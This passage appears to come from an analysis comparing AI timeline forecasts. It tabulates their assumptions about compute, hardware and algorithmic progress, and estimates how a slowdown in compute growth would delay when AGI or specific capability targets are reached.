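| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI does nearly all valuable work for under $25 an hour, at scale | 46% chance that chip and power production grow enough | At most 100-fold in 15 years | 60% chance that someone finds the algorithms | 0.4% chance by 2043 |
| Nesov | Second 2,000-fold rise in training compute after 2028 | Stops growing around 2029 unless AI earns enough; revised to 1.1-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year | Not counted | About 2050, revised to 2045 |
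| *GATE* | AI can do most or all tasks | Whatever maximises the value of consumption | Depends on research spending, up to a physical limit | Same rule as hardware | Most tasks within two decades |
| Whitfill and colleagues | One-month software tasks | OpenAI's projection to 2030, then its final growth rate | 2018–2025 trend | Slows in proportion to compute | 4 years later at 50% reliability, 7 at 80% |
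| AI Futures Project | AI can do all of a leading developer's coding | Growth slows as chips and investment become scarcer | Part of the compute projection | Depends on experiments, staff and AI labour | About 1 year later from slower growth in compute and staff |

*GATE* has no single official date, but its median settings give AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI will almost certainly not arrive by 2043. Much of the disagreement arises because *GATE* leaves out robots, wars and regulation, and assumes that software alone can replace human workers in every task.

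To make the delays comparable, the table applies the same slowdown to every forecast, with annual compute growth falling from 3x to 1.68x after two years. It shows the delay to a target that the old trend would have reached in 3, 5 or 10 years. In the middle column, software keeps improving 3x a year. In the last, software progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

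| Wait on the old trend | Delay if software growth holds | Delay if software slows with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 5 years | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 years | 2.9 years | 8.9 years |

The estimated delay depends heavily on the distance to the target and the link between software and chips. For a target about five years away, the AI Futures Project's estimate of one year is at the bottom of the range. Also counting experimental compute raises it to two years, still slightly below the middle. Whitfill and colleagues find a four-year delay for one-month tasks, which is longer than the last column would suggest for a target so close. They must therefore have assumed a deeper slowdown than a fall to 1.68, and they took it from a spending plan that OpenAI made in 2025.
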